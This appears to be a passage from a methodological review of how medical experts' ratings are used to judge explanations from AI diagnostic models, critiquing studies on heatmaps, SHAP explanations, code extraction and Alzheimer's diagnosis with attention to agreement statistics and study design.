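Jin and colleagues compared MSFI with two simpler measures that use the same masks. Feature portion is the share of the heatmap that lies inside the tumour. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the heatmap and mask overlap, divided by the total area they cover. An expanded study by Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, repeated the comparison with 30 neurosurgeons, without IoU.

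| Measure | Correlation with average rating, 6 surgeons | Correlation with average rating, 30 surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| MSFI | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Feature portion | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| IoU | 0.26 | – |

The new idea in MSFI was to weight the scan types, which came directly from the surgeons' comments. MSFI nevertheless predicted the surgeons' ratings no better than feature portion in the first study and barely better in the second. The weighting may have helped so little because the formula ignores the strength of the colours, or because the surgeons who did not comment cared less about scan types.

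The highest of these correlations, 0.59, means that MSFI accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the average ratings (0.59 squared). It would account for less of the variation in one surgeon's ratings, because averaging smooths out individual differences.

The figures from the first study are also imprecise, because sixteen methods and two scans make at most 32 heatmaps. With 32 independent heatmaps, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.43 would run from about 0.10 to 0.68, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.26 could easily be due to chance.

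### SmoothGrad's high rating and low test score

The surgeons gave their highest average rating, 0.7, to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly altered copies of an image to reduce noise. But SmoothGrad scored only 0.03 out of 1 on a test of faithfulness.

For that test, Jin and colleagues needed a model whose reasons they knew. They generated artificial brain scans with round tumours for lower-grade gliomas and irregular ones for high-grade. The tumour's shape always matched the correct grade on T1C, but only 70% of the time on FLAIR. The other two scan types contained no useful information.

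A model trained on these scans could have learned to use T1C, FLAIR or both. Jin and colleagues tested this by making the two show different shapes. The model was 99% accurate when only T1C showed the right shape and 0% accurate when only FLAIR did. It therefore relied on T1C, and a faithful heatmap should mark the tumour there. With an importance of 1 for T1C and 0 for the rest, the MSFI is the share of the T1C heatmap that lies inside the tumour. SmoothGrad's average MSFI was 3%.

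The surgeons scored heatmaps from a three-dimensional network trained on data from real patients, while the faithfulness test used a different network that took single artificial slices as input. A method can be faithful for one model and not for another, so we can't conclude from this that the surgeons preferred an unfaithful method.

SmoothGrad did much better in another test on the real scans. Jin and colleagues blanked out the image bit by bit, starting with the areas each heatmap marked as most important, and measured how much faster accuracy fell than with a random order. SmoothGrad came fourth of the 16 methods. In the enlarged study, it was among the best methods on this kind of test and the best at ranking the four scan types by their importance to the model. The ranking of methods on artificial scans had no significant correlation with either result. Removal tests also have problems,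 since a partly blank brain scan is unlike anything the model saw in training, but these tests did use the model that the surgeons were judging.

LIME and the plain gradient method are better examples of a mismatch. LIME scored best on the removal test, but the surgeons' average rating for it was only 0.1. The plain gradient method tied for the worst score but had an average rating of 0.6.

The ratings rest on very little data. The published figure for the gradient method is 0.6 ± 0.6 (mean ± standard deviation). On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean and standard deviation can both round to 0.6 only if they come from two or three numbers. Four methods averaged 0.6, so SmoothGrad's lead over them could be due to a single heatmap.

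### Masks in place of ratings

Jin and colleagues presented MSFI as a way to automate the surgeons' judgement. This is attractive because once specialists have drawn the masks, researchers can score any number of methods on every scan in a test set and get the same result each time. Jin and colleagues also reviewed 102 papers that used explanation methods in medical imaging and found that 35% evaluated the explanations only with computed measures and 8% with a study of physicians.

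Researchers had already compared heatmaps with marked regions in images of other parts of the body. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) evaluated eight methods on chest X-rays, and all eight failed at least one of the paper's criteria. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) also compares heatmaps with marked regions, and calls a heatmap plausible if its most active area lies on the marked lesion.

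But a mask shows where the tumour is, while the surgeons assessed whether a heatmap fitted their clinical judgement about the tumour's grade. Both grades of glioma involve a tumour, so a heatmap that colours all of it evenly can get a perfect score against the mask without marking anything that distinguishes one grade from the other.

Which heatmaps do well also depends on the measure. Feature portion and MSFI only penalise colour outside the mask, so a map that colours a single point inside the tumour on each scan gets a full score. IoU also penalises leaving parts of the mask uncoloured, so a map that marked only an irregular edge would score low, even if a surgeon thought the edge was the best evidence of a high grade. None of the 16 methods averaged more than 0.08 on IoU.

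Measures that don't penalise a heatmap for leaving parts of the mask uncovered can use rougher masks, which saves experts' time. The enlarged study's second task was detecting tears in the knee's meniscus. The first author, who has a medical degree, drew boxes around the whole meniscus rather than the tear, so colour on healthy parts of the meniscus also counted as correct.

Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Jin and colleagues warn against treating experts' markings as the correct explanation. They add that a faithful heatmap may reveal a pattern doctors did not know about. *Evaluating Explainability* proposes using several levels of reference, from exact outlines of lesions to indirect clues in their surroundings. That would credit a wider range of good reasons, but experts would still have to decide in advance which clues count.

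### Why the surgeons disagreed

The six surgeons hardly agreed on the heatmaps, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16 and a Fleiss' kappa of −0.017. With 30 surgeons, kappa was 0.009 and alpha rose to 0.528, still below the usual minimum of 0.667. Jin and colleagues concluded that doctors' judgements of heatmap quality could be very subjective. Subjectivity may explain the low agreement, but there are several other possible causes.

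One is the choice of coefficient, because kappa counts a 70 against a 75 as a complete disagreement. Suppose two surgeons score four heatmaps.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 70 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Surgeon B | 75 | 25 | 55 | 95 |

The raters agree almost perfectly, but kappa is −0.14 because they never gave the same number. Alpha, calculated with squared differences, is 0.98. On a scale this fine, a kappa near zero is a poor indicator of whether experts agree, which may be why kappa stayed near zero in the enlarged study while alpha rose.

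Alpha can also be low when surgeons rank the heatmaps identically but one scores more harshly. If one surgeon gives three heatmaps 80, 60 and 40 and another gives them 50, 30 and 10, the order and the gaps are the same, but alpha is only 0.24. Researchers can check for this by also comparing the surgeons' rankings. If the rankings agree, the disagreement is mostly about how to use the scale.

The wording of the question may have added to the confusion. A surgeon could take "match with your clinical judgment" to mean that the heatmap marks the tumour, that it uses the right scan type, or that it supports the right grade. These readings diverge most when the model is wrong. If a heatmap marks the tumour accurately but the predicted grade is incorrect, one surgeon may give it 90 for its location and another 10 for supporting a mistake. Separate questions about location, scan type and grade would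 distinguish these judgments.

Chance is another possibility, since six people judging heatmaps of two scans provide too little data for a stable coefficient. Adding raters makes alpha more precise but does not raise or lower it on average, so the increase to 0.528 suggests that the first estimate was too low by chance or that the second set of heatmaps was easier to tell apart.

Differences in expertise probably explain less of the disagreement. All six were neurosurgeons early in their careers, and a group that also included senior neuroradiologists might have disagreed more. Inexperience could still have lowered agreement if some of them were unsure and guessed. To measure this, researchers can show each expert a few heatmaps twice. A surgeon who scores the same map 75 and later 40 is unsure, while surgeons who repeat their own scores but differ from each other hold different opinions.

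The heatmaps may also have been hard to read. The surgeons in the enlarged study understood that the colours marked areas important to the prediction, but were often puzzled about why those areas were important, even when they matched what the surgeons knew. One said, "I didn't understand why my eyes were being driven to those spots". A heatmap marks a place without identifying what is there, so two experts can have different things in mind when they rate the same red patch.

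### Radiologists naming the highlighted areas

In a study of lung cancer screening, *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022), Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues asked 36 radiologists to describe what they saw in the highlighted areas of CT scans. The radiologists had 11.5 years of experience on average, so their disagreements are harder to attribute to inexperience than those of the six neurosurgeons.

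The radiologists, recruited at a conference, looked at 20 cases, five of which the model had misclassified. They drew boxes around areas on the scan or its heatmap and described them in the words they would use in a report. Gandomkar and colleagues merged words with the same meaning and grouped boxes that started close together, which reduced 1,009 annotations to 41 areas. The radiologists who annotated an area all agreed on its main label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", for only five of the 41 areas (12%). A nodule is a small lump that may be cancer, so the two labels have very different consequences.

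The 12% figure overstates the disagreement, because a single dissenter was enough to break the agreement. Each area averaged about 25 annotations. If every radiologist independently had a 92% chance of choosing the usual label, all 25 would still agree only about 12% of the time. Average agreement rates ranged from 50% for malignant cases that the model had called benign to 72% for benign cases that it had classified correctly. Agreement was almost perfect for some vessels, so the disagreement was concentrated in the other areas.

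Some of it was probably due to the study design. The radiologists saw only one slice of each scan, and a vessel that runs through a slice can look like a round nodule. Ordinarily they would scroll to the neighbouring slices to see whether the shape continues. They also knew the model's output, which may have influenced their wording.

The instructions also explained the colours incorrectly. Gandomkar and colleagues had made the heatmaps by occlusion, so red marked tissue that influenced the model's cancer score, which could include a healthy vessel. But the radiologists were told that blue to red meant a low to high probability of abnormality, so a radiologist who followed the instructions had a reason to call such a vessel a nodule.

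Gandomkar and colleagues suggest adding labels to heatmaps, for instance by matching them to phrases from existing radiology reports. In a study of plausibility, researchers can more simply ask the experts to name what is highlighted before they rate it. If one radiologist writes "vessel" and gives a heatmap 20 while another writes "nodule" and gives it 80, the researchers will know that the two disagreed about the scan before they considered the model's reasons.

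## Specialists who saw the model's answer beside the explanation

Collecting an expert's own answer to every case takes time, and some researchers skip it. They show the case, the model's answer and the explanation together and ask whether the explanation makes sense. An expert who says yes may already have had the same reasons in mind, or may have adopted them on reading the explanation, since seeing an answer can sway the person judging it. Researchers can't tell which happened unless the expert answered the case before seeing the model's answer. In studies without that step, much depends on the exact question, the answer options and how the researchers chose the cases.

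### Nine specialists and 18 blood cells

In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that sorts white blood cells into six types from microscope images. A neural network classifies each cell, and a separate program measures features a haematologist would recognise, such as the cell's size, the roundness of its nucleus and the colour of the material around the nucleus. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns to predict the network's answer from these measurements, and SHAP explains the random forest.

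The SHAP scores therefore describe a stand-in model for the network. The two models gave the same answer for 98.9% of cells but could have reached it in different ways.

Nine haematologists and laboratory technologists each looked at 18 images, shown with the model's prediction and an explanation based on SHAP. They rated whether the explanation and the features it named aligned with their own reasoning, choosing from "agree", "somewhat agree", "somewhat disagree" and "disagree". Cheong and colleagues counted "agree" and "somewhat agree" together and reported 96.9% agreement, which is 157 of the 162 answers.

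| Answer | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 127 | 78.4% |
| Somewhat agree | 30 | 18.5% |
| Somewhat disagree or disagree | 5 | 3.1% |

Three of the five negative answers were about the same image. The model had called the cell a large granular lymphocyte, but the dissenters thought it was a reactive lymphocyte. Most of the recorded disagreement was therefore about the cell type, although the question was about the model's explanation. The paper also reports the 96.9% as agreement with the predictions in its abstract, but as agreement with the explanations in its results.

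A specialist can agree with a model's explanation even when its answer is wrong. *Pathologist-Like Explanations Unveiled* (2023) describes a system that identifies the type of a white blood cell and lists attributes such as whether it contains granules. A senior haematologist found the attributes more than 80% accurate even for cells that the system had misclassified. A participant shown such a cell in the blood-cell survey would have needed separate questions about the cell type and the attributes.

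### Checking the reported spread

Cheong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 8.35 percentage points for the agreement rate, and individual rates from 94.4% to 100%. These figures cannot describe the same thing. A rate of 94.4% is 17 out of 18, so if that was the lowest, five specialists disagreed once each and four never did, which gives a standard deviation of only about 2.9 points.

The 8.35 is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the agreement rates for the 18 images. All nine specialists agreed on 15 images, eight agreed on two, and six agreed on the disputed lymphocyte.

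The published 95% confidence interval for the average specialist, 92.6% to 100%, doesn't fit the individual rates either, which would give about 94.7% to 99.2%. The published interval would fit if one specialist had disagreed three times and two others once each, but the first specialist's rate would then be 83.3%, well below the published minimum.

The average is 96.9% under both patterns, but in the second, one person gave every negative answer that was not about the disputed lymphocyte. A table of all 162 answers would show which pattern occurred.

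### Four options and no midpoint

A specialist with no clear opinion had to choose a side, so some of the 30 "somewhat agree" answers may have reflected mild approval and others indifference. With a neutral option, agreement would have been 87.7% if half of those 30 people had chosen it and 78.4% if all of them had.

Researchers sometimes leave the midpoint out of a rating scale because respondents can use it to avoid thinking about the question. *Should Survey Likert Scales Include Neutral Response Categories?* (2024), a RAND study, tested this choice in a randomised experiment with a survey of teachers. The results support including a neutral option in new scales. Although the respondents were teachers rather than haematologists, the advice is relevant to researchers who study explanations because most of them write their own questionnaires.

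A midpoint answer of "neither agree nor disagree" can mean that the explanation is mediocre or that the expert cannot judge it. A separate "cannot judge" option avoids this ambiguity. Whatever the scale, researchers should publish the share of each answer. Cheong and colleagues reported the share of full agreement, so readers can work out how much of the 96.9% comes from weaker agreement.

### The ceiling and the choice of cases

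A *ceiling effect* occurs when nearly all ratings are at the top of the scale. A better explanation then has no room to score higher. The kappa paradox can also appear, in which kappa is low even though raters mostly agree. In the blood-cell survey, two specialists picked at random would have rated about 95% of the images on the same side of the scale, but Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the counts, is only 0.12.

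Kappa can also be misleadingly high when evaluators pass almost every explanation. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, two evaluators checked 100 explanations written by a language model. Each passed 99 of them on all four criteria, and kappa was 1.0 because both rejected the same one. If they had rejected different explanations, they would still have agreed on 98 of the 100, but kappa would have been −0.01.

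Cheong and colleagues compare their result with a threshold of 50% and conclude that agreement was well above a simple majority. But 50% would be a natural baseline only if the specialists had answered at random. A control explanation, such as a textbook description of a different cell type, would have shown how readily the specialists agreed with a poor explanation.

The choice of cases can also produce a ceiling effect. Cheong and colleagues do not report how they chose the 18 images. The network classified 99.84% of cells correctly, so a random sample of 18 would contain no errors about 97% of the time. To include errors, the researchers would have had to select misclassified cells deliberately.

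They had a good way to find difficult cases. For each cell, they calculated the gap between the network's confidence in its answer and the random forest's. The gap averaged 0.04 when both models were right and was much larger otherwise. They suggest that cells with a gap above 0.1 may need closer review. Including several such cells in the survey would have tested the explanations where they were most likely to fail.

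Some researchers ask experts to rate examples from their own paper. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists rated the same reports on normal and abnormal heartbeats that the paper's figures present as case studies, and 11 agreed that the reports increased trust in the model's prediction. Researchers tend to pick figures that show a method working well, so these ratings may not hold for reports produced in routine use, although the paper calls the heartbeats representative.

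The blood-cell study also collected data that could have supported a stricter test of plausibility. Cheong and colleagues asked experts to rank the features that matter for each cell type. They used the rankings to remove important features one by one and retrain the random forest. After five removals, its recall for basophils (the share of them it found) fell from 0.97 to 0.47, which shows that the features carry useful information. Comparing the experts' rankings with SHAP's would have shown how closely the explanations matched the reasons experts gave for a cell type in general, rather than in response to a particular explanation.

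The 96.9% supports the claim that qualified staff who had seen the model's answer rarely objected to the reasons beside it, but not that they would have given those reasons themselves.

### Twelve heatmap methods cut to three

Researchers can also preselect the explanation methods. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026) started with 12 variants of heatmap methods for a model that recognises five retinal diseases and healthy retinas on cross-sectional scans. One ophthalmologist and one AI specialist scored 100 heatmaps per variant from 0 to 4. Three methods went on to a survey in which 21 ophthalmologists rated them on ten scans, also from 0 to 4. The researchers had invented one of the three, TRAST.

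| Method | Screening: ophthalmologist | Screening: AI specialist | Screening: average | Survey: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAST | 3.38 | 3.25 | 3.32 | 2.49 |
| CGFM | 3.03 | 3.36 | 3.20 | 1.41 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.14 | 2.94 | 3.04 | 1.67 |
| Self-attention | 2.35 | 3.17 | 2.76 | – |

Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM, and CGFM combines Grad-CAM with a map similar to TRAST. The CGFM screening scores are for the variant with the highest average, but a later comparison in the paper shows a different variant, so it is unclear which one the 21 specialists rated.

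The AI specialist belonged to the research team, which Maliagkani and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. Their scores probably made little difference to the shortlist, because on the ophthalmologist's scores alone, TRAST would still have come first and Grad-CAM++ would still have qualified, along with another variant of CGFM.

The screening criteria are a bigger concern. The two assessors gave low scores to heatmaps with colour outside the layers of the retina. Suppose a model had learned to recognise a disease from a mark that one scanner leaves in the background. A faithful heatmap would colour that mark, so the assessors would give it a low score, and the specialists would see only heatmaps from methods that did not reveal the problem.

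The screening also predicted the survey results poorly, since CGFM was ahead of Grad-CAM++ in the screening but behind it in the survey. One of the nine rejected variants might therefore have beaten Grad-CAM++, or even TRAST. The survey can show that TRAST was the most plausible of the three finalists, but not of all 12.

To guard against favouritism, Maliagkani and colleagues kept the 21 specialists unaware that one method was new and showed them the heatmaps in random order. But the inventors of a method can also influence a comparison by how they set up the competing methods. Several of these, including Grad-CAM++, were designed for convolutional networks, and the team had to adapt them to a transformer, a different kind of network. A poorly adapted method would score worse even with unbiased raters, so it would help if another group repeated the comparison.

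TRAST had the highest or joint-highest average rating on all ten scans. Four of the specialists rated another 20 scans, and Grad-CAM++ beat TRAST on five of them. Maliagkani and colleagues write that the scans represented all six classes, but every scan in their results shows one of the five diseases. The survey therefore provides no evidence about heatmaps for a healthy retina, where it is hard to say what a good heatmap should mark.

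### Fit with the model's diagnosis

The 21 ophthalmologists rated how consistent the highlighted regions were with the model's diagnosis. The blood-cell specialists compared the explanation with their own reasoning. An expert who disagrees with the model can give opposite answers to these two questions.

Suppose the model diagnoses a macular hole, a gap at the centre of the retina, and the heatmap marks that spot. An ophthalmologist thinks the scan shows diabetic swelling off to one side. The heatmap could get a 4 because it fits the model's diagnosis, but it doesn't fit the ophthalmologist's reasoning at all.

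An advantage of asking about the model's diagnosis is that experts can answer even when the model is wrong. But their answers are weak evidence of whether they would have looked at the same places. A high rating supports only the claim that the coloured region is a reasonable place to find evidence for the stated disease.

This limit is especially clear with TRAST. The transformer divides a scan into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. TRAST compares each patch with the average of the whole scan and colours the patches that differ most. This calculation does not depend on which diagnosis the model chose, whereas Grad-CAM++ starts from the model's score for the predicted disease.

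The specialists therefore rated TRAST highest for fit with the diagnosis, even though it does not use the diagnosis. This can happen because a disease often makes part of the retina look unusual, and a map of unusual patches tends to highlight that part. TRAST's high ratings so far cannot show that it explains why the model chose one disease over another. Maliagkani and colleagues say that the ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and that smoother heatmaps may simply look more convincing.

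### One physician and four extracts per code

Hospitals label each patient's stay with standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) describes a model called CAML, trained to predict these codes from the summary doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. For each code, CAML weights every part of the text, and the four-word phrase with the highest weight serves as the explanation.

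One physician judged explanations for 100 predicted codes. For each code, he saw its description and four extracts, each a four-word phrase with five words of context on either side. The extracts came from an ordinary convolutional network (CNN), CAML, logistic regression, and a program that selected the phrase most similar to the code's official description. He did not know which method had produced which extract. He marked an extract "informative" if it adequately explained the presence of the code, and could mark especially good ones "highly informative".

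| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the code description | 48 | 20 |
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| CNN | 36 | 13 |

The matching program uses only the code and the text, with no predictive model, so it works much like a control explanation that is plausible by design. The physician found its extracts informative about as often as CAML's. An "informative" mark therefore shows that the extract supports the code, but gives no evidence that a model used the extract.

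Mullenbach and colleagues point out that they gave the matching program an unfair advantage by leaving out the roughly 12% of cases where no phrase resembled the description. If those counted as failures, its score would fall to about 42 per 100. The other methods might also have done worse on those cases, so the lower score does not prove that CAML was better.

The physician could mark several extracts for the same code, or none, so an extract nearly as good as the best one could also get credit, unlike in the Bayer survey. Because the physician saw the four extracts together, an odd or wrongly predicted code would lower the scores of all the methods.

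Only one physician marked extracts, so inter-rater agreement cannot be calculated, and another physician might well have marked different ones. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians rated how understandable and actionable three kinds of explanation were. No pair of clinicians reached a weighted kappa of 0.4 for any of them, even though weighted kappa treats close ratings as smaller disagreements.

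The scores also measure this one physician's judgement imprecisely. If the marks for CAML and the CNN were independent, the 95% confidence interval for their ten-point gap would run from about −4 to 24 points. A paired test, which compares the two methods code by code, could be more precise, but it requires a record of which method produced each extract.

### Reproducing the result without the method names

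In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) tried to reproduce the evaluation by Mullenbach and colleagues, who had shared the extracts and the physician's marks. The shared file did not record which method had produced each extract or which hospital summary it came from. They traced each of 99 examples to a single summary, but the extracts in the remaining example could have come from any of three.

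Wood-Doughty and colleagues used the released version of CAML and rebuilt the other methods to work out which method had produced each extract. They then assigned each method the extract it weighted most heavily. In six of the 99 examples, they assigned an extract to more methods than the number of times it appeared, so at least some assignments were wrong.

They also trained a classifier on the physician's marks to evaluate a new method that he had never seen. The classifier predicted whether he would have found an extract informative, and they tested it on examples left out of its training. The table gives the number of informative extracts, out of 100 in the original study and out of 99 in the others.

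| Method | Original study | Reassigned extracts | Classifier's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the code description | 48 | 48 | 41 |
| CAML | 46 | 54 | 47 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 43 | 47 |
| CNN | 36 | 46 | 51 |

With the reassigned extracts, CAML moved ahead of the matching program and the CNN ahead of logistic regression, even though the physician had changed none of the marks. The classifier ranked the CNN first, although the CNN had come last in the original study.

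In this test, the classifier predicted his marks correctly 60.6% of the time. He had found about 42% of the extracts informative, so always predicting "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time. Accuracy rose to 67.2% in an easier test, in which the classifier's training data included his marks on other extracts for the same code.

A final version of the classifier classified 65 of the new method's 99 extracts as informative, compared with 48 for the next best method. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues accounted for the classifier's uncertainty, the intervals overlapped, at 39 to 59 for the new method and 34 to 52 for the next best. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on one set of marks and say further evaluations should collect new ones.

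Researchers can avoid losing this information by publishing a spreadsheet with one row per judgement, listing the case, the method, the position on the screen, the rater and the answer. Blinding requires them to hide the method names from the rater, but they still have to keep a record of which method produced each explanation.

### Reviewers who did not know the predicted risk

In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, Lella, Nabi and colleagues (2026) describe how three specialists reviewed the explanations of a model that predicts gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that develops during pregnancy. For each patient, the specialists received the ten factors that had contributed most to the prediction. They did not know which model had produced the list or whether it had put the patient in a high or low risk category. They judged whether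 each factor was clinically plausible for that patient, and a factor passed if at least two of the three accepted it.

The new model's agreement score was 82%, compared with 75% for gradient boosting (another method based on decision trees), 72% for a random forest and 65% for logistic regression.

Reviewers who know that the model predicted high risk may anchor on that prediction and look for ways in which a slightly raised blood pressure could matter. Hiding the risk category makes them judge the blood pressure against the patient's record instead. But they then cannot say whether the factor supports the prediction, so a factor can pass more easily than under the blood-cell or retinal question. A well-known risk factor such as body mass index, for example, will seem plausible for many patients.

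Lella and colleagues had also reduced the 230 variables in advance to more than fifty that they considered clinically important. Ten factors picked at random from that set might have scored well too, so a random list would have been a useful control. The gap between the models is more informative than the 82%, because the reviewers could not favour a model they did not recognise.

The majority rule also raises the score. If each of the three reviewers independently accepted 73% of the factors, about 82% of the factors would get a majority. Lella and colleagues say they measured agreement between the reviewers with Fleiss' kappa, but they don't give the result.

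The paper also describes the source of the 82% in other ways. In one passage, five medical professionals examined 300 randomly selected cases. In another, the percentage is the overlap between the model's top factors and those that clinicians identified, which would be a much stricter test than accepting factors from a list. According to the description of the three blinded reviewers, the score covers every patient in the test set. That set contains 15% of the 10,482 pregnancies, so each reviewer would have had to judge about 15,700 factors for a single model.

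If the 82% came from the blinded review, it is evidence that the model mostly listed factors that specialists considered relevant to the patient. If it instead measured overlap with factors that clinicians had identified themselves, it would be much better evidence that the model and the specialists relied on similar reasons.

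## Alzheimer's experts who made a diagnosis before seeing the model's

The blood-cell specialists saw the model's answer before giving their own. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024) asked eleven experts in Sweden who treat or study Alzheimer's disease to diagnose five patients each from the patients' measurements. The experts, who included geriatricians, neuroradiologists and neuropsychologists, saw the model's diagnosis and its reasons only after giving their own diagnosis. Because their answers were recorded first, we can work out how much of their disagreement was about the reasons and how much was about the diagnosis.

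### The model and the chart

The model sorts people into three groups: normal cognition, Alzheimer's disease, and mild cognitive impairment (MCI), which lies between the two. It uses 13 measurements, including age, gender, memory scores, brain volume and signs of the proteins amyloid and tau. It is a graph convolutional network, which links people with similar cognitive test scores, so each person's prediction depends partly on the people they are linked to. It was right about 80% of the time on test data, but it misclassified 35 of the 95 MCI records.

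Tekkesinoglu and Pudas calculated each attribution by deleting one measurement and recording how much the probability of the predicted diagnosis changed. If the probability of mild cognitive impairment falls from 70% to 55% without the memory score, that score's attribution is 15 percentage points. The experts saw the attributions as bars with short written reasons. A second set of bars showed the evidence for the model's second most likely diagnosis.

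For each patient, the experts first gave a diagnosis and a confidence score from 1 to 10. After seeing the model's output, they judged whether its prediction and reasons were both correct, only the prediction was correct, or the prediction was wrong. They also rated their agreement and explained the rating in writing.

### Reworking the 71%

Of the 55 diagnoses, 43 were right and 12 were wrong. The experts accepted both the prediction and the reasons in 71% of the responses, accepted only the prediction in 14%, and rejected the prediction in 15%. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas present the 71% as experts' confirmation that the explanations were correct.

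The whole numbers that best fit these percentages are 39, 8 and 8. The paper also reports that experts rejected the model's prediction in eight of the 12 wrong diagnoses. The rest of the table follows from these figures, so it depends on the rounded percentages.

| Expert's own diagnosis | Accepted the model's diagnosis | Rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Wrong | 4 | 8 | 12 |
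| Total | 47 | 8 | 55 |

All eight rejections came from experts who had misdiagnosed the patient. If the experts hadn't made a diagnosis before seeing the model's, a reader could have taken the 15% as a sign that the model was wrong or its explanations were poor.

The 71% is also the wrong figure for the plausibility of the reasons, because it counts every rejected diagnosis against them. The experts could not reject the diagnosis but call the reasons sensible. Of the 47 responses that accepted the diagnosis, 39 (about 83%) also accepted the reasons. Of the 43 in which the expert had independently reached the same diagnosis, between 81% and 91% accepted the reasons, depending on how many of the other four did.

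In those four responses, the expert first gave a different diagnosis, then accepted the model's. That is a third of the wrong diagnoses, although with so few the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 65%. The chart may have persuaded these experts, or the model's answer alone may have been enough. A group that saw the answer without the chart would have helped to show which.

A diagnosis counted as wrong if it differed from the one in the dataset, which clinicians had made with more information. The experts had no account from a relative and did not know how well the patient managed everyday tasks. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas think this missing information may explain many of the errors. The experts got all 22 diagnoses of the two Alzheimer's patients right, so the 12 errors were all among the 33 diagnoses of the other three patients. One ambiguous patient could therefore account for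 most of the rejections, as one disputed lymphocyte did in the blood-cell survey.

### The cases nobody saw

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas showed the experts only patients whom the model had classified correctly. At 80% accuracy, the model would classify all of five randomly chosen patients correctly only about a third of the time.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 43 responses | None shown |
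| Expert wrong | 12 responses | None shown |

The researchers chose only cases that the model had diagnosed correctly, so an expert who approved everything the model produced would have looked like an excellent judge. For the same reason, the experts' 78% accuracy can't be compared with the model's 100%.

The top right cell would show whether experts who were right kept their diagnosis when the model gave a wrong one with a convincing chart. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas acknowledge that explanations of wrong predictions might still look rational, and that including some might have changed the 71%.

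The bottom right cell, where the expert and the model are both wrong, is the more worrying one if they make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's own mistaken one, the expert gave it more weight. The paper also cites a study of recurring ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Such cases made up two thirds of all errors in that study.

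Blind predictions let researchers find these cases, though they can't prevent them. If the Alzheimer's study had included wrong predictions by the model, the researchers could have checked whether experts who made the same mistake also approved of the model's reasons.

### "It is MCI because the gender is male?"

One expert wrote this comment about a prediction of MCI and added that they did not understand the model's rationale. The reason looks implausible because being a man is not a symptom of cognitive impairment, but the training data contain a pattern that the model could have learned.

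| Diagnosis in the dataset | Women | Men | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 399 | 355 | 47% |
| MCI | 458 | 637 | 58% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 160 | 203 | 56% |

Among the records without Alzheimer's disease, 59% have MCI. The share is 64% for men and 53% for women, so gender carries a little information about the diagnosis. (The paper gives this difference a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁸, the same as for amyloid. Recalculated from the counts, it is about 10⁻⁵, and some people appear in the data more than once, which makes even that figure too small.)

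The chart was therefore probably faithful. Across the test data, being female counted toward normal cognition and against MCI under both SHAP and the paper's own method. The two methods could share a flaw, but the pattern in the data makes their result believable.

The expert had good reason to object to the model, since the imbalance may reflect who volunteered for the research project. Age raises a similar problem. The people with MCI were slightly younger on average than those with normal cognition, and Tekkesinoglu and Pudas warn that this may not be true elsewhere. Changing the chart or the attribution method would not fix either problem. The researchers suggest giving demographic information less weight in the model, using experts' views of how much each kind of data should matter.

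The experts' ratings of their own understanding of the model are harder to interpret than the remark about gender. They gave a median rating of 8 out of 10 for whether the explanations let them understand how the AI reached a decision. They then guessed what the model would predict for five new patients and were right 35 times out of 55. These guesses don't show that they had learned how the model works, because an expert could have made the same guesses by diagnosing the patients. For one MCI case, two experts thought the neuropsychological tests had supported the model's prediction, but those tests had counted most strongly against it.

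### Radiologists who followed right and wrong suggestions

The strongest reason to collect an expert's answer first is that a suggestion can change it. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had 92 radiologists score both breasts in 15 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, which gave 2,760 decisions. The researchers wrote the 30 "AI" suggestions themselves and made eight of them wrong on purpose.

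The radiologists gave the right score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their average errors were also mostly in the same direction as the errors in the suggestions.

The 50-point gap probably overstates the effect. All the radiologists saw the same suggestions for the same mammograms, so the breasts with wrong suggestions may have been harder to score. Showing each image with a correct suggestion to half the radiologists and a wrong one to the other half would have removed this problem. The radiologists could also open the suggestion whenever they liked, and did so in 84% of cases, but the study did not require them to record a score first. Requiring this would have shown how often the suggestion changed a correct score into a wrong one.

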